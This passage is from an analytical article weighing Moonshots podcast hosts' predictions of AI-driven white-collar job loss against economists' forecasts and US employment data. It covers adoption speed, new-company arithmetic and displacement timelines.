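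He has asked more of AI companies. In April he said Anthropic should publish a roadmap for the 80% of software developers he expects it to displace, so they know what to learn next. Moonshots' *Elon's $60B Cursor Bet, Claude kills SaaS, and OpenAI's Mass Departures*, a second summary of the same episode, also includes this appeal and the view that corporate upskilling programmes such as Meta's may be only a temporary fix. A roadmap would cost Anthropic little, but it would help only if the company knew which skills will still be valuable in five years.

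Blundin has not offered a detailed plan for people who lose their jobs. He hasn't said how large a basic income should be, who should receive it or how it should be funded. When a listener asked who was dealing with the loss of gig work such as driving for Uber, he answered that "no one is thinking it through for you". He said that he and his colleagues meet governors all the time and see almost no movement. He advised the listener to ask an AI what to do next.

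### Giving people something to do

Blundin said that even if his employees' shares make them rich, that "doesn't give you something to do". He thinks giving people something to do is partly a job for product designers. He joked that consumers use AI to check the Red Sox score. He imagines a room at home, like the holodeck in *Star Trek*, from which a person would emerge "a happy, changed, capable, functional person". The room would need far more computing power than today's chatbots, but he expects that power to be cheap.

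He hasn't explained how such a room would work, and a machine at home may not be what people without jobs would need most. Yang told the hosts that young people now get together about half as much as his generation did in their twenties, and he worries that AI companions will make this worse. Blundin shares some of that concern. He told the school superintendent that people socialise far too little, and that students should experiment with AI in groups and discuss what they find.

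## Where others disagree about speed and the number of jobs

Blundin's co-hosts accept most of what he says about AI's abilities. They disagree with him mainly about how quickly employers will act, and some expect new companies to hire the people old ones let go. Blundin is closer to that view than his starkest remarks suggest. In late March 2026 he predicted two or three years of "huge amounts of job disruption" and said "things will be good again" by 2030 or 2032.

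### How quickly employers will act

When Blundin said in episode 247 that AI would soon be able to do all white-collar work, Ismail and Wissner-Gross raised two objections about speed. According to AICV, they said that employers would have difficulty adopting AI and that roles vary a lot. Two account managers at the same firm may do quite different work, so a company that automates one job can't simply copy the result to the next. AICV adds that the panel never settled where the bottleneck was.

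They had gone into more detail three weeks earlier, in episode 242. In StationLM's transcript, Ismail says large companies will take much longer than startups to hand their work to agents, which gives the economy time to adjust. Wissner-Gross doubts that many of them will manage it at all. A consultancy that bills by the hour loses revenue whenever AI shortens a job, so he expects firms that charge for results to take its customers. If he is right, many office workers will lose their jobs because their employers lose business, even if those employers never adopt much AI. That would probably take longer than replacing workers directly with AI, but the employees would have less control over it.

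Blundin's best answer is that reluctant companies can be bought. He said private equity firms were "having a field day" buying businesses with good cash flow and automating them, because AI could do a job for 10%, and soon 2%, of what a person costs. Ismail added that Anthropic and OpenAI were both working with private equity firms to do this. This is a serious reply to Wissner-Gross, because a new owner doesn't need the old managers' support. But Blundin gave no source for the 10%, and a buyer still has to get the automated version to work. He said agents could now analyze a target company in a thousandth of the time it used to take, but that speeds up the analysis much more than the rebuilding.

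Neil Thompson, who studies automation at MIT, explains in a 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast why the rebuilding is slow. He says an AI system that can do a task still needs all the relevant information, which may be in private records, and must be cheap enough to be worth using. Much of the routine work that people in the 1980s thought computers could take over was never automated. He expects large businesses to automate first, and many less valuable tasks to take a long time to automate or never be automated.

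Some of this is less of a problem than it was. OpenClaw gave Vestmark's AI access to the company's email, and if the cost of running models keeps falling as fast as Blundin expects, price will rule out fewer uses. Thompson's point about reliability is harder to answer. A company can trust Excel to multiply two numbers correctly, so it can build Excel into a process without having someone check the results. AI can do far more than Excel, but somebody often has to check its work, so part of the job remains.

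Research by Anthropic supports the view that adoption is well behind capability. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers found that AI could in theory cover most tasks in management, law, finance, computing and office administration, but that in most sectors people used Claude for only a fraction of them at work. They attributed the gap to legal constraints and technical hurdles. The study measured use of one company's model, so it will have missed work done with ChatGPT or Gemini. It also can't show how long the gap will last. According to *Elon Musk vs. Sam Altman, AI Job Loss, and OpenAI's $852B Valuation*, an Nvidia survey that the hosts discussed in episode 247 found that companies were adopting AI faster and that 88% of those using it reported higher revenue. Nvidia has an interest in such findings because it sells AI chips, and higher revenue could lead a company to hire more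 people.

Public opposition might slow job displacement too. Episode 248 of Moonshots (2026) opened with the news that Maine had passed the first statewide ban on data centres. The ban wouldn't stop an insurer in Portland from using a data centre in Virginia, but similar bans in many states could make computing scarcer and more expensive.

Neither co-host consistently expects change to be slow. Ismail called Nvidia's support for OpenClaw the biggest thing to hit business in decades. Wissner-Gross was struck by a real job advertisement from the technology company G42 that was open only to AI agents, and thought the world was "painfully close" to many jobs for which humans need not apply. Their forecasts seem to differ from Blundin's by a few years. That difference is very hard to settle by argument, but it matters a great deal to people who rely on their wages to meet long-term commitments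 such as a mortgage.

### Ismail's case for new jobs

Ismail has made the optimistic case since at least June 2025, when he debated Mo Gawdat in episode 176. According to Ray Data Co's *AI Experts Debate AI Job Loss*, he compared AI to the cash machine. Economists usually say that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers each one needed, so banks opened more branches and kept employing plenty of tellers.

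The comparison works when a machine does only part of a job. A new branch needed tellers because a cash machine couldn't open an account or deal with a customer's complaint. If Blundin is right that AI will do all of an office worker's job, a company could open a new office without hiring anyone, and the comparison would fail.

Thompson explains more precisely what happens to jobs that AI only partly automates. He says the effect depends on whether the machine takes over the expert part of the work or the easy part. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the routes. Many more people could then do the job, so wages fell while the number of drivers rose. Spellcheckers took over the easy part of proofreading, and there are now fewer proofreaders, but they do harder work and earn more. Employment in an occupation can therefore grow while its workers become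 worse off, and Ismail addresses only the number of jobs.

By March 2026, he had estimated in episode 240 of Moonshots that a company would soon need only 20–25% of its current staff, but that there would be five times more companies, so he was "not worried about the job side". Five days later he said there would be four or five times more companies and that he expected almost no disruption to overall employment.

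One hundred companies with 100 employees each have 10,000 jobs. If each company keeps 20–25 people, 2,000–2,500 jobs remain. The table shows the total number of jobs if the number of companies then rises to 400 or 500, depending on how many people each new company employs.

| Companies in total | Staff at each new company | Total jobs | Share of the original 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20–25 | 10,000–12,500 | 100–125% |
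| 400 | 20–25 | 8,000–10,000 | 80–100% |
| 500 | 5 | 4,000–4,500 | 40–45% |
| 500 | 1 | 2,400–2,900 | 24–29% |

Ismail's sum works only if the new companies are about as big as the shrunken old ones. That is an odd assumption on *Moonshots*, whose hosts celebrate companies with hardly any staff. Wissner-Gross thinks there is a trillion-dollar business in turning every individual into a "one person unicorn", a $1 billion company with a single employee. Episode 246 featured a startup that helps people create one-person AI conglomerates, according to StationLM's *SpaceX Goes Public, Claude's Mythos Release, and the US Data Center Delay*. Diamandis shares Ismail's estimate that companies may shrink to 20% of their staff, and Summify's *AGI Is Here* reports that he pointed to a doubling in the number of people who run a business alone. If every new company had only one employee, it would take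 75–80 of them to make up for the jobs lost at each old one.

Some companies that use AI heavily are still hiring. One is Every, a small media and software company, which says that its internal chat has about as many agents as people. It has grown from four employees to around 30 since the days of GPT-3, and its staff found that automation created more work for humans. But Every is young and growing, and would probably have hired people anyway. Its example is useful to Ismail because it shows that a company can use AI heavily without having a tiny staff, though it doesn't show what the average new company will look like.

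Finding enough customers is a bigger difficulty. If old and new companies each produce as much as a company did before with a fifth of the people, customers would have to buy five times as much to keep everyone employed. Reaching that level would take seven years at the growth rate Musk predicts and 38 years at the latest US rate of 4.3% a year. Companies could cut staff long before there were enough customers to support five times as many companies.

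When Musk predicted that AI would satisfy every human desire, Wissner-Gross replied that desires would grow with the supply, until perhaps "everyone gets their own planet". He may well be right, but more demand creates jobs only if companies need people to meet it, and AI would presumably do that work.

### What Blundin and Gawdat expect

Blundin agreed with Ismail's staffing estimate and compared it to a target he had set at the companies he controls. He wants 80% of their costs to go to tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for processing and generating, and 20% to salaries, with an even split as the first step. He advised listeners to be among "the 20% that's still there", because no employer would bother to cut payroll after that.

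This confuses a change in spending with a change in the number of employees. A company that now spends $1 million on salaries could reach the target by cutting that to $200,000 and spending $800,000 on AI. If it grew enough to afford it, it could also keep everyone and spend $4 million on AI. Blundin assumes that most companies will cut salaries. A spending target could also make adoption look faster than it is. Wissner-Gross said that employees at some AI labs already compete to use the most tokens, and Diamandis asked whether people would simply waste them. Blundin thought this was no problem because another AI could review how everyone had used their tokens.

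He also made his forecast of a recovery by 2030 or 2032 in this discussion, but he didn't explain what would cause it or say whether "good again" meant that people would have jobs. Possible causes are Ismail's new companies and an economy so rich that people needn't work. The forecast is hard to reconcile with what he told listeners in April, that everyone will have to be a founder, joiner or investor. Given the forecast, he and Ismail may expect similar things by the early 2030s and disagree mainly about how bad the years before then will be.

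In June 2025, Gawdat forecast 20–40% unemployment in some sectors within two to three years, or between June 2027 and June 2028. Metacast's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), a summary of an interview it dates to 1 June 2026, gives his forecast as 30% displacement in certain sectors by 2028. In the same interview, he warned of possible civil unrest by 2027 if governments don't prepare. He has kept roughly the same date for a year, which is to his credit, since many forecasters postpone theirs as it gets closer.

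Blundin's prediction is less extreme than it sounds because it covers only "certain sectors." The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, also speaking to Goldman Sachs, says the most vulnerable US workers are the eight or nine million in customer service and back-office jobs. If 30% of them lost their jobs, 2.4 to 2.7 million people would be out of work, or about 1.5% of American workers. That would be a disaster for them and their towns, but national unemployment might not rise much.

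His charge that the panel's optimism reflected "problems of privilege" is a better objection to Ismail than his numbers are. Ismail adds up jobs at the end of the process, when the new companies exist. Quartz quotes an expert named Keum, who describes AI as a two-part shock in which companies are already using it to cut labour costs, while the new products and services that would create jobs could be years away. A founder with savings can wait for those jobs, but a laid-off claims processor with two months' rent in the bank can't, and may have to take whatever work is available, even if Ismail's total eventually reaches 125%.

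Ismail answered that many people would discover an entrepreneurial side if they had to, and Diamandis supported him with a figure that 36% of Gen Z call themselves entrepreneurs. But plenty of people who call themselves entrepreneurs earn very little from it. The panel's better example was trucking, where companies said they couldn't fill their vacancies. If AI takes jobs that nobody will do, it displaces no one at first. That could also apply to some office jobs, though probably not to the junior posts that graduates are competing for.

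### What the data and the economists say

American employment figures don't yet look like a collapse. Farsight, the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, reports data from *The Economist* showing that white-collar employment rose over the past three years and that office workers' pay lead over manual workers grew. The number of software developers in the US rose by about 7%, radiologists by 10% and paralegals by 21%. Routine back-office work was the main exception.

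The case of paralegals is especially hard to reconcile with the view that AI has already begun to eliminate office jobs, since much of their work is reading and drafting documents. Ismail can also point to the fastest-growing groups, which include jobs too new to have a settled name. Employment in "other mathematical science occupations" has risen by about 40% since late 2022, and real wages in them have risen by about a fifth.

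But most of those three years came before agents like OpenClaw could read a company's email and act on it, so the figures mainly cover the period when office workers had chatbots. Totals for an occupation also don't show who is getting hired, so they neither confirm nor rule out the freeze on junior hiring that the hosts described in April.

Joseph Briggs, who leads the global economics team at Goldman Sachs Research, estimates that AI is reducing US job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month across technology, management consulting, graphic design and similar work. Over a year that is at most 180,000 jobs, or about a quarter of 1% of the country's 70 million office workers.

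He expects the effect to grow. Goldman forecasts that AI will displace about 9% of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years, but that unemployment will rise by less than one percentage point in any single year and almost all of those people will eventually find other work. Briggs points out that the US already creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. A 5% increase in job creation would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over the decade, which equals the number of workers displaced.

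This reassuring result depends on the job losses being spread over ten years. Andrew Yang has predicted on *Moonshots* that AI will displace 20–50% of white-collar workers within one to two years, according to StationLM. The low end of that range is 14 million people, almost the same as Goldman's number. But job creation would have to rise by nearly a quarter to absorb 14 million people over two years, and by nearly half to absorb them in one. Goldman and Yang could therefore disagree about whether there will be a crisis even if they agreed on how many people will have to change jobs.

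Goldman's forecast also depends on its assumption that workers will produce about 15% more once every company has adopted AI. It uses the historical relationship between productivity and displacement to get from that gain to its 9% figure. Blundin expects a far larger gain. Office workers make up roughly 40% of American workers, so if AI did all of their work, the number at risk would be more than four times Goldman's. The forecast is weak evidence against him because it assumes that AI will have a much smaller effect than he predicts. The disagreement is about whether 15% is right, and the history of earlier technologies can't settle that if AI can do things they couldn't.

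Acemoglu is more pessimistic than Briggs about new jobs, but his forecast is still far from Blundin's. He expects net job losses of less than 2–4% within five years, with a few more layoffs or slower hiring starting to show in 2027. He thinks most employers are waiting for reliable products that need little setup, like Microsoft Office. Programming is an exception because programmers know how to instruct AI and check what it produces. That is a good reason not to generalise from software companies like Blundin's, although it will become a weaker one as agents get easier to install.

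Acemoglu expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers and neglect AI that helps them. He also argues that history doesn't guarantee a recovery, because no economic law makes job creation keep up with job destruction. Briggs's main evidence is that new kinds of work produced about 85% of job growth over the past 80 years. That is a good reason to expect new jobs this time as well, but weak evidence on whether they will arrive before people's savings run out.

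A lack of disruption in the labour market in 2026 can't refute a forecast about 2028. An economist counting telephone operators in 1919 would have seen no sign of the job losses to come. Thompson's research does suggest that there should be some warning, because he has found that AI's abilities usually spread gradually and seldom arrive suddenly. Blundin told Yang that job loss was "a 2026 thing" that would become huge in 2027. His prediction for 2026 already looks too early, unless the losses are mostly among people who would otherwise have been hired. If office employment is still growing at the end of 2027, his prediction for that year will be wrong too.
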